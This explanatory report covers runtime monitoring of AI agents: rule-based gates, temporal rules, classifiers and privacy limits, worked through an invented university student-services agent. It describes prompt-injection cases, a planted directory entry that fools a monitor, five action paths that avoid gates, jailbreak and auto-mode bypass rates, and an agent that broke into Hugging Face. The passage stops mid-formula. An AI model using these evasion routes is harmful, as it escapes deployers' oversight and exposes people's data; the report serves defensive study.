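# Runtime monitoring and filtering of AI agents' tool use and outputs, and the limits set by privacy

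## What is there to watch when an AI agent works, and who can watch it?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. A tool call is a structured request for an action, such as running a program, querying a database or sending a message. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. Runtime monitoring means checking this work as it happens or soon afterwards, rather than testing the model before anyone uses it. An institution can check a tool call before it runs, filter the text that goes in and out, keep a log, or send an alert to a person. All of this requires a person or a program to read what the agent reads, which in an office includes other people's letters. How much an institution can monitor therefore depends partly on the technology and partly on what privacy law and its own promises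 allow.

Several parties are involved when an AI agent works. The provider is the company that runs the underlying model. The deployer is the institution that uses the agent and connects it to other systems. Those systems may belong to other companies, called tool owners.

### From reading to acting

Agents increasingly change things as well as look them up. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside systems. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which modify something, such as by editing files, sending emails or moving money. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from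 21% to 71%. Most of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

Stein measured "use" by counting downloads of software packages, not tool calls, and could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers (small programs that each bundle one or more tools) to download figures. Each installation counted as one use of every tool on the server, so installing a browser server with twenty action tools added twenty action uses, even if no agent ever used them. The sample also leans slightly towards software developers, with IT tools making up 90% of downloads, against 80% of recorded uses on Smithery, a registry of such servers. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites the rise as a change in the tools that agents use, which goes slightly beyond what the study measured. A chart caption in *How are AI Agents used?*,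 the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the same research, gives a different starting share, 24%. The direction of the change looks solid, though the exact levels are less reliable.

Data on actual calls are less alarming. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls from its own customers' traffic. By Claude's own classification, 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where a programmer can undo most mistakes. An office that answers letters can undo fewer of them, because most of its work is sending email.

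### One session, step by step

In an invented example, a university's student-services office runs an agent that reads a shared mailbox, queries student records and sends replies. A student emails to ask whether she can postpone Thursday's exam because her father is in hospital.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that follows. The student's email activates the runtime, the software that surrounds the model. The runtime assembles a system prompt from the office's standing instructions, tool descriptions and any stored memory, then starts a message list with that prompt and the email. The model reads the list and writes the next step. If that step is a tool call, the runtime executes it, appends the result and sends the longer list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime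 reaches a limit on steps.

Checks are possible at six points along this path, starting with the instruction. Staff have told the agent to answer questions about exams and deadlines, and to look up only the record of the student who is writing. A reviewer can check who last changed that text and whether it permits more than the job needs. The instruction can't guarantee that the agent will comply, though. Pirch and colleagues point out that written guidance of this kind only steers the model, and that later text can override it.

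The next thing to watch is the material the agent reads. Besides the new email, the agent searches the mailbox for earlier messages about the student and finds one from her flatmate, who wrote in confidence last week that she was worried about her. Anybody who knows the address can write to this office, so the material might also contain a prompt injection, which is hidden text meant to redirect the agent. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested fed trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. Incoming mail is therefore easiest to check before the runtime adds it to the list, while it is still separate from trusted text.

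The model may then write out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before an action. Here it might note that the student seems to qualify for a deferral and that her exam date is missing. A monitor that reads this text can sometimes catch a bad plan before the agent acts on it.

Then the agent calls a tool to request the file for a certain student number from the records system. A gate, a check between the agent and the tool, can compare that number with the sender's and allow the call, refuse it or pass it to a person. The gate may apply fixed rules or use a classifier, a model that sorts text or actions into categories such as allowed and blocked.

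A monitor can also inspect the tool's result. The office wants an exam date, but the database returns the entire record, including an unpaid fee and a disability adjustment. A content filter, which blocks, redacts or flags text based on what it contains, can remove those fields before the model receives them.

The last thing to watch is the final output. The agent saves a draft that explains the deferral form correctly but adds that the office has heard from her flatmate, and then sends it. Sending is itself a tool call, with the reply as its content, so in this office the check on the output is also the last chance to block a tool call before the flatmate's confidence is irreversibly disclosed.

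The records query deserves as much attention as the email because it moves a student's file into text that goes to an outside company. Stein's scheme would still count it as perception, since nothing in the database changes. Retrieving patients' medical records was also among the riskier groups of calls in the Anthropic sample, averaging 4.4 on a ten-point scale, compared with 3.6 for deploying fixes to live web applications.

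### What each party can see

The table shows what can be seen from three positions, assuming that one outside company hosts the model and another hosts the student records.

| Point in the session | Provider | Deployer | Owner of the records system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Text sent to the model | All of it | Nothing |
| Material read | Whatever the runtime forwards | All of it | Nothing from the mailbox |
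| Chain of thought | All of the written text | As much as the provider returns | Nothing |
| Tool call | The request, but not whether it ran | The request and its execution | Queries to its own system |
| Tool's result | What goes back to the model | All of it | What its own system returned |
| Final output | The text, but not its delivery | The text and the sending | Nothing |

A model provider sees requests from many customers but little of what happens around each one. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider observes only what crosses its own interface, not the agent's tools or the environment it runs in. Anthropic reports similar limits from experience. Each request may contain a lot of text, but the company has no reliable way to join separate customer requests into sessions. It also cannot tell whether a financial trade that Claude orders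 takes place, or whether a person later reviews the work. A provider can see more when it also supplies the agent. In Claude Code, its own programming product, Anthropic can follow whole sessions.

The deployer is best placed to watch an agent because it runs the agent's loop. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the same observation about whoever operates the system, and adds that the operator may choose not to collect what it can see, out of respect for users' privacy. A deployer also has ways to monitor agents that no manager of human clerks has. Agents can automatically record their activity in detail, and, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes, developers can read their intermediate reasoning. But a university that rents a model does not see inside it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) cautions that reasoning in words does not always match the model's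 internal state, so even a complete chain of thought is only evidence, not proof, of why the agent acted.

The tool owner sees only a small part of the agent's work, partly by design. One design principle of the Model Context Protocol is that tool servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full history stays with the application that runs the agent. This protects the student, since the records company never learns about her father. It also means the company can't tell an ordinary lookup from one that a stranger's email prompted, because both arrive as valid queries from an authorised account.

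In 2026, an agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in the evaluation that had produced it. According to Chocron and colleagues, nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI as the company responsible, and attribution came only when the two investigations connected. They propose placing a distinctive string or pattern where the agent will read it, then asking the provider to search a narrow window of its logs for it. This works only if the provider has kept logs, which some confidentiality commitments rule out.

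The gap may widen as agents deal with one another. For example, the student could have her own agent write to the office. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) warns that such interactions can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach.

### Whose information passes through

A session's trace is the ordered record of its instructions, material, reasoning where available, tool calls, results and outputs. The student is the most obvious person in it, and it may include her question, exam date, fee and disability adjustment. Her father appears as a patient, though he never wrote to anyone. The flatmate wrote to what she thought was an office staffed by people, and she may not know that an agent retrieved her message.

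The staff member is easier to overlook. If she approves drafts before they go out, the trace can record what she approved, when, and how long she took, which makes it a record of her work as well as the agent's. Chan and colleagues point out that where agents act for people in many activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. They note that logs may count as personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Privacy law may then give each of these people some say over the logs.

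### Preventing, detecting, reconstructing

Monitoring can serve three aims, which make different demands on the data. The first is prevention, which means stopping an action before it happens. Prevention matters most when the action can't be undone. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, lists sending communications as irreversible, alongside financial transactions and deleting data. Checking messages before the agent sends them serves this aim but causes delay, some of which falls on the student with an exam on Thursday.

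Detection means noticing a failure early enough to limit the harm. It comes too late for the first reply that mentions a flatmate, but if the agent repeats the mistake all morning, an alert after the fifth reply can protect the next hundred students. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Chan and colleagues observe that a real-time monitor finds only problems it can recognise as they happen, such as a breach of a clear rule or a leak of sensitive information.

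Reconstruction means establishing afterwards what happened and why. If the flatmate complains three weeks later, the office needs to know which messages the agent retrieved, what it wrote and whether anyone approved it. Some of that may never have been recorded in usable form, because current agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records that enterprises need for monitoring, according to Partnership on AI.

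The three do not affect privacy equally. Chan and colleagues insist that real-time monitoring does not require stored logs, and compare it to a messaging service's filter that deletes harmful content without archiving the chat. Reconstruction does require a stored record, and because some harms surface slowly, there is reason to keep that record longer. An office could therefore reasonably check everything and keep little, though it would then have less to offer the flatmate.

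### How often a check goes wrong

Three quantities describe the errors of any check. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks or flags. The false negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through. The base rate is the share of all checked actions that are harmful. A vendor who quotes only one of these tells buyers little about how well a check works, since a check that flags everything has a false negative rate of zero.

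Suppose the office handles 2,500 emails in a term, and each takes four tool calls: search the mailbox, query the record, save a draft, send it. That makes 10,000 calls. Suppose ten are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%, and the check has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%. It flags nine of the ten harmful calls and misses one. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Staff receive some 109 alerts, of which nine are real, or one in twelve. In general, with base rate *b*, false positive rate *f* and false negative rate *m*, the share of alerts that are real is

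*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

When *b* is very small, the harmless calls swamp the result even if *f* looks excellent.

One response is to check fewer calls. If all ten harmful calls are sends, and the office checks only the 2,500 sends, the base rate among checked calls rises to 0.4%. The same check then produces about 25 false alarms and nine real ones, so roughly one alert in four is genuine. This improvement depends on the assumption that all the harmful calls are sends. If the agent had looked up the wrong student's file, the provider would have received that file well before any check on the outgoing email.

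The base rate is also the hardest of the three to know, because a check's own statistics don't include the harmful calls it misses. The false positive rate depends on whether it is measured per call or per email. At 1% per call, with four calls to an email, those 100 false alarms could hold up nearly 4% of the students who write in.

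## How do fixed rules check a tool call before it runs?

Fixed rules give the same result whenever the same tool call is made in the same circumstances, so an auditor can reproduce a decision months later. Because no model is involved in the decision, a cleverly worded email can't change how the rules are applied. However, someone has to write the rules in advance, using facts that a program can look up.

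### From the intercepted call to the recorded decision

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source gate with a fairly typical design. A small library sits between the agent's runtime and the model. When the model's response contains a tool call, the library pauses the agent and passes the tool's name and arguments to a separate gateway. The gateway extracts all text from the arguments, through up to 32 levels of nesting, because an attacker could hide a command deep inside structured data. If there is too much to unpack, it treats the call as suspicious. It then compares the text with 22 patterns typical of known attacks, such as database commands inserted into a search field, and checks the call against the deployer's policies.

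The gateway can allow the call, block it, or hold it for a person to review. While a call is on hold, the agent is paused and the reviewer sees the tool, the full arguments and the warning signs. The gateway signs a record of every decision and links it to the previous record with a cryptographic hash, which exposes any later change. In *AGENTAO*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) also distinguish between actions the model proposes and actions the host application authorises, but they don't claim that this formally guarantees safety.

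AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a suite its developers compiled from published techniques. It also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all ordinary database queries with an "or" condition that resembles a common attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, small compared with the second or more a model takes to respond. The delay and the false positives are probably more informative than the perfect score, because the attacks came from categories the patterns cover, and Yuan and colleagues accept that new variants may get through.

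Generic patterns also aren't written for this office's work, so the office needs its own rules. An email that sends one student's file to another student contains no attack pattern. Conversely, AEGIS's pattern for personal details such as email addresses would match nearly every message the office sends.

### Two rules for the student-services agent

In symbols, a gate is a function *g*(*c*, *s*). Here *c* is the proposed call, meaning the tool's name and its arguments, and *s* is the session state, meaning whatever the gate remembers or can look up, such as who sent the email that started the session. Each rule that applies to the call returns allow, ask or deny. If *D* is the set of those answers, then *g*(*c*, *s*) is

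- deny, if *D* contains deny;
- ask, if *D* contains ask but not deny;
- allow, if *D* contains only allow;
- a default that the office has chosen, if *D* is empty.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) combines rules in this way, but with only allow and deny. Its machine-checked proofs show that adding an allow rule can never cancel a denial, and that the order of the rules doesn't affect the result. Both properties matter in an office where several people edit the policy over the years.

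The student-services office might start with these two rules, and a default of allow for searching the mailbox:

```
on get_record(n):   allow if n = student_number(sender)
                    otherwise deny

on send(to, body):  deny if there are more than five recipients
                    ask if there is an attachment
                    otherwise allow
```

When the student asks about Thursday's exam, the agent requests record 4417. The gate gets the sender's address from the mail server rather than from the agent, looks up her record number in the university directory, finds 4417 and allows the call. If a planted email leads the agent to request 4418 as well, the numbers differ and the gate refuses. The rule on sending can't forbid all outside addresses, because applicants write from private accounts and expect an answer.

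Rules this simple can also help an agent succeed more often. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four of them on an airline benchmark called τ²-bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed request even if the written policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. The rules check each proposed change against the database and, if they block it, return a reason so that the agent can try something else. With gpt-4o-mini, a small, old model, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second set of runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

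Nearly all of the improvement came from one gate, which checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation and was right all 161 times it fired. Another of the four gates was right only 5% of the time, so a good result for a set of rules is little evidence that any single rule works. A newer model, gpt-5.2, went from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test, and the confidence interval for the gain almost reaches zero. In a retail setting where the tools already refused forbidden requests, the gates added little. Similarly, the office's rule on records would be redundant if the records system refused to return another student's file.

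The office shouldn't copy one of this study's design choices, which is to let a call go ahead if a gate crashes. That is reasonable when the aim is to complete bookings, but a gate that protects student files should block calls when it fails.

### Rules about the order of calls

Suppose the agent's mailbox search also turns up a message from a stranger, telling it to send a copy of every student file to an outside "archive" address. The agent complies, pasting the record into an ordinary email with one recipient. The table shows what happens under the two rules above, and then with a third rule added that blocks email to outside addresses once the agent has read a record.

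| Proposed call | Record read earlier? | Two rules only | With the order rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | No | Allow | Allow |
| Get record 4417 | No | Allow | Allow |
| Send a reply to the student's university address | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| Send a message to the outside address | Yes | Allow | Deny |

The last call looks exactly like a harmless answer to an applicant, and it would go through in a session where the agent had read no record. It is dangerous here because the agent read a record earlier. A rule that checks only the current call cannot distinguish the two cases.

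Temporal rules, which refer to the order of events, handle such cases. The order rule in the table has the form "never after". With □ for "at every point from now on", it reads

□(*read record* → □ ¬*send outside*).

A gate can't check actions the agent hasn't taken yet, so it applies the same condition backwards. When the agent tries to send something outside, the gate checks whether the agent has already read a record. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) rewrites a rule on erasure in this way. Once a person has asked for deletion, no message may disclose that person's identity.

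Other rules require one action to come before another. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop's agent that must identify a customer before opening an order. An agent under DynaGuard, a guardrail that relies on a language model, told an unidentified user about an order. The paper's system, Agent-C, requires that an earlier customer lookup succeeded and that the customer it found owns the order. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, tests each proposed call against the trace so far. If the call would break the rule, Agent-C makes the model generate another.

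With Claude Sonnet 4.5, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within policy rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within policy rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The 100% follows almost directly from the design, since Agent-C doesn't let through any call that breaks the specification. The small rise in completed tasks is more interesting because it suggests that strict ordering needn't make an agent less useful.

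Results look worse when the rules are generic. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval", covering deletion, switching off protections, payments, sending data out and changing settings. The test replayed recorded sessions through a monitor without running any agent. The rules flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, a collection of harmful sequences made up mostly of harmless-looking calls. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, they flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless sessions. If the office's mail resembled those test tasks, the rules would interrupt about 730 of its 2,500 emails a term.

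Much of this comes from the recordings. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and can't approve anything later, so a rule that requires earlier approval can never be satisfied. The monitor also flags a legitimate assistant's emails and payments.

Kekatos and colleagues then tried a narrower rule for email, which triggers only if no earlier tool result listed the recipient in a contact or directory field. On AgentDojo's office tasks, false alarms fell from 15.2% to 10.9% of harmless sessions, and detection fell from 42.5% to 39.2% of successful attacks. A similar rule for bank payments cut false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0% but lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. The harmless samples are small, 46 and 25 sessions, but pooling recordings from other models confirmed the reduction. Under the email rule, the office's agent could write to a student whose registered address is a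 private one, which the order rule in the table would refuse.

Attackers can exploit this refinement. When the researchers planted one line that looked like a directory entry for the attacker, the monitor accepted the attacker as a known contact in 99% of the office sessions it had previously flagged, and in 94% of the banking sessions. They fixed this by making the monitor trust an address only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had made. The planted line then never worked, and neither detection nor false alarms changed. An attacker who controls the directory itself could still get through. For the university, a "known address" has to come from the student records system, never from mailbox text that looks like a record.

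The order rule is also blunt because it records that the agent read something but not where the information went. Tether tracks this by giving each file a sensitivity label and passing the label on when a command copies the file. In its main example, an agent uploads a status report, copies a confidential inventory over that report, and tries the same upload again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, although the two commands are identical. To find out what a command does, Tether runs it in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back network requests, and commits the effects only if the policy permits them.

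On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether stopped every attack whose actions it could trace, with false positives in 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless sessions. Sistla and colleagues leave out attacks that break no rule about data flow and actions on systems they cannot trace in detail, including database queries. Tether would help the student office less than these figures suggest, because it avoids false alarms mainly when data moves from file to file without passing through the model. The office's agent reads the record into its own context, and from then on Tether would treat everything the agent writes as potentially sensitive, so in effect the blunt order rule would apply again.

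### What a gate can enforce in principle

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that watches a program and intervenes when it violates a rule can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule for which every violation happens at a definite point and cannot be undone by later actions. Formally, let *P* be the set of all infinite sequences of actions that comply with the rule. *P* is a safety property if, for every infinite sequence *x* outside *P*, there is a number *n* such that no sequence beginning with the first *n* actions of *x* belongs to *P*. "No outside mail after reading a record" is a safety property because once the forbidden email is sent, no later action can make the sequence comply.

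Suppose the office wants every reply about an exam to be followed at some point by a copy to the student's adviser. This rule has no deadline, so the agent could always still send the copy, and a violation never becomes final. A gate that allows the reply will therefore never catch an agent that never sends the copy, while refusing the reply would disrupt an agent that was about to send both.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described a more powerful monitor in 2005, called an edit automaton, which can hold actions back and reinsert them later. It could hold the reply until the copy appeared and then release the two together. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that a gate for agents is strictly weaker than this, because it must decide on each call before the call runs and can't undo an irreversible effect. Ray's example is a payment that must eventually be followed by a confirmation.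 In practice the office can often reverse the order in such a rule and refuse any reply until the adviser's copy has gone out. The reversed rule is a safety property, though the adviser may sometimes get a copy of a reply that the agent never sends.

Ray also shows that such a gate can enforce a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory is enough to tell, after any series of actions, whether the policy still holds. That memory can contain particular values, such as a student number, and running counts, such as emails per recipient. Counts that only go up, as with a daily limit, are manageable, but if a policy uses two counters that can also go down, basic questions about the policy can become undecidable.

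This result assumes that the gate always knows the relevant facts. Ray gives the example of an email and payments assistant with three policies: a daily cap on transfers, no messages after the user revokes access, and no personal data to unapproved recipients. A program can check the first two, but deciding whether an email contains personal data takes a judge that sometimes errs. For each tolerated false negative rate *m*, the judge's information determines a lowest achievable false positive rate *f*, and no combination of rules built on the same information can get below it. Under certain statistical assumptions, calibrating the judge on past examples can guarantee a limit on false negatives, but sometimes only by blocking everything.

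Ray warns that error rates from recorded sessions may not hold once the gate is running, because an agent that meets a refusal does something different next. This applies to the replays on AgentDojo and STAC, where no agent had to react to a refusal. The airline study is stronger in this respect because its agents worked with the gates in place.

### When a rule depends on interpretation

Kahani and colleagues measured what happens when exact rules rest on uncertain labels. Their monitor, C-Trace, checks four principles of European data protection law: consent, purpose limitation, data minimisation and erasure. Before it applies a rule, it labels each message and tool call with the categories of data it contains and the purpose it serves. The minimisation rule, for example, is

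*C*(*e*) ⊆ *N*(*e*),

where *C*(*e*) is the set of data categories in a tool call *e*, and *N*(*e*) is the set that the call's purposes require. The office's agent would break it by including a disability adjustment in a call that needs only an exam date.

They tested the monitor on agents for a shop, an airline, a hospital and a bank. All four agents did whatever users asked, so only the monitor could prevent a violation. With perfect labels, no attack succeeded and no harmless dialogue triggered an alarm. The researchers then removed labels at random to measure how many violations the monitor missed, and separately added false labels to measure how many harmless dialogues it stopped. The table gives the worst result across the four agents and all attack types.

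| Rate of label errors | Highest attack success | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |

The logic of the rules was the same in every row. Missing labels did not weaken the rule on purposes at all, because it relies on a purpose that the deployer assigns to each tool in advance. Rules that rely on a reading of the text inherit any errors in that reading. Random errors may understate the problem, since an attacker can choose wording that the labelling program is likely to miss.

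Perfect labels would not settle every case either. As a check, Kahani and colleagues gave a language model the text of the law and asked it to find violations in the unmonitored sessions. Its findings matched their own definition of a violation in 88% of cases overall, but in only 71% of consent cases. They attribute the gap to real ambiguity about when using a support channel for a new purpose requires new consent. The student's email raises the same kind of question. She wrote that her father is in hospital, and a program would have to decide whether repeating this in a reply discloses health information, and about whom.

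When a fact can be recorded outside the conversation, relying on that record is safer. C-Trace accepts consent only from the application's own consent mechanism, so a user's message saying "I already consented yesterday" does not count as consent.

Some facts exist only in the text, so *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model fill in narrow fields, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Fixed rules, which a solver has checked for gaps and contradictions, then make the decision. If the source of an argument is uncertain, the rules can require a further step before the call goes ahead. Narrow questions are easier to test than an open request to judge whether an action is safe, which is a task for classifiers. But if the model fills in a field wrongly, the rules will apply the wrong answer. In the office's hardest case, no field in the mail system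 marks the flatmate's message as confidential, so a fixed rule could protect her only by treating all third-party mail as confidential.

### Actions that never reach the gate

A gate can check only the actions that pass through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and compares them with eight ways of placing controls, including having none. A gateway in front of remote tool servers checks one path, ordinary tool requests sent over HTTP. It checks three if the deployer also routes local tool servers through it. The permission system inside the agent's own runtime checks five.

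Five paths avoid every control that works above the kernel, the core of the operating system, and combining such controls doesn't help:

- file or network operations that a tool's own code performs directly;
- traffic through another program on the same machine;
- jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler;
- background processes that keep running after the tool call has ended;
- requests that a tool server sends back to the agent.

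A control in the kernel could in principle check 13 of the 15 paths. However, it can detect only that some process opened a file or made a connection, not which tool or session caused it. That isn't enough information to enforce a rule such as "only the sender's own record".

Toyoda and colleagues tested their analysis by running 15 scripted actions through each arrangement and comparing what the control reported with what the kernel recorded. When a gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit was combined with the runtime's own permissions, the controls checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and reading credentials, took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a kernel-level control, checked seven actions and missed eight, including all seven tool calls. The measurements cover only four of the 15 paths, and the rest of the comparison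 follows from the designs. "Checked" also means only that the action reached a control, whether or not the control made the right decision.

Delayed effects can cause the same problem in an ordinary mailbox. If the student-services agent is allowed to edit mail settings, a single call can create a rule that forwards all future messages to an outside address. The gate checks only that call, because the mail server then forwards the messages without the agent. The office's simplest protection is to give the agent only the search, query, draft and send tools it needs, with no access to settings, a command line or a browser. Browser and computer-control tools, which accounted for most of the growth that Stein recorded, would give the agent many more ways around the gate.

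## How do classifiers judge what an agent reads, does and says?

A fixed rule can compare a student number with a sender's address. Institutions use classifiers for questions that fixed rules can't answer, such as whether an email hides an instruction or whether a reply repeats something the office heard in confidence. Many classifiers produce a score, and whoever runs one sets the threshold above which the system blocks or flags a case. A lower threshold catches more harmful cases but also stops more harmless ones.

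### Screening what the agent reads

Prompt-injection screening checks a tool's result before the agent receives it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the version in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A detector on Anthropic's servers scans files, web pages, command output and replies from outside tools. If a passage looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the system still passes it on, but adds a warning to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request. Because the agent still gets the text, a false positive does little harm, but a correct detection helps only if the agent heeds the warning.

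This would be harder in the student-services office, because nearly every email there asks for something, whereas a programmer's agent has little reason to expect instructions in a web page. Either a student or an attacker could write, "Please ignore my last message and send the form to my new address." The difference is whether the sender has the right to ask, which a gate can check more reliably by looking up the sender than a classifier can by reading the wording.

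Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. Auto mode combines this screening with a check on actions, and with it on, no attack succeeded against the three Claude models tested. But with permission checks bypassed and no other safeguards, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average. Because the models resisted nearly every attack on their own, the test could hardly measure what the screening adds.

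The same test is more informative about Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access, and 5.83% of the time when a second model reviewed its riskier commands. This drop is evidence for checking an agent's actions rather than for screening what it reads.

Zero successes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent tests. Zero successes across 72 distinct scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% on new ones. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a researcher named Rehberger got past auto mode in three or four of every five attempts in August 2026, in samples that Rehberger calls small.

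Attackers can also try more than once, since anyone who knows the office's address can write to it repeatedly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test using 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Filtering what the agent says

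Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, the output filters with the best published measurements, guard against detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The office will rarely see such outputs. Anthropic's staff write a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what is allowed, and train the classifiers on artificial examples generated from it. The rules allow help with chemistry homework, for example, but not instructions for making chemical weapons.

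The first version, from 2025, used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of harmless queries rose by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, the original announcement, says this rise was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

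*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which reads each reply together with the prompt because a reply can look harmless by itself. It also scores the text while the model is writing, so it can stop a reply partway through. The office wouldn't need that feature, since it can check a complete draft before the agent sends it.

Cunningham and colleagues built the new system in steps and paid people to attack each design. They counted a serious failure whenever a single attack strategy got usable answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

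| Design | Computing cost relative to the older design | Serious failures found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

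Reading both sides together seems to have helped, although there were few failures. The last three designs had one, two and five failures, which is too close to rank them.

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first version, but this compares it with an earlier 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals, measured on a different sample. In the side-by-side comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The final rate is still low, and if it held for the office's 2,500 emails a term, the classifier would block about one of them.

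An average doesn't show who gets blocked, though. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. At a university, most wrongful refusals would probably affect chemists and biologists.

Personal data is harder to filter than weapons advice, because whether it may be shared depends on who receives it. An agent may tell the student about her own unpaid fee but must not tell her flatmate. Pattern matching can find a student number because it has a fixed format, but it can't reliably find a statement like "her father is in hospital". A classifier might recognise that statement as health information, but a filter that removed all health information would also delete the details of a disabled student's extra exam time from a message to her.

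Programmers face a similar problem with secrets such as passwords. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that developers write for coding agents with the permission settings that could enforce them. It gives "never commit secrets" as a rule that no permission pattern can check. Anthropic has since given auto mode explicit rules about which kinds of confidential information may go where. Before the agent publishes code, the system looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same upload can be routine in one place and a leak in another.

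The office could do something similar by giving its filter the draft, the recipient's identity and the names of any other people the draft mentions. The reply that says the office has heard from the flatmate would then go to a member of staff, while a reply about the student's own adjustment would go straight out. This is less restrictive than treating all third-party mail as confidential. The error rates for weapons filters don't show how well the office's filter would work.

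### How a cheap first check cuts the cost

Running a second model over everything is expensive. The first constitutional classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced them, estimates this kind of overhead using the average length of 1,000 prompts and replies from real traffic.

A cascade lowers the cost by sending everything through a cheap check and only the suspicious cases to an expensive one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, which used a cheap layer to reject most candidates quickly. If the first check costs *c*₁ per exchange (a prompt with its reply), the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *e* of exchanges, the average cost is

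*c*₁ + *e* · *c*₂.

In the two-classifier design, the small model cost about a third as much as the larger one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. Setting *c*₂ to 1 gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half the cost of running the larger model on everything. The first check accounts for most of that total, so the next step was to make it nearly free.

Cunningham and colleagues did this with a linear probe. As a language model processes each word or part of a word (a token), it computes a long list of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

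*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

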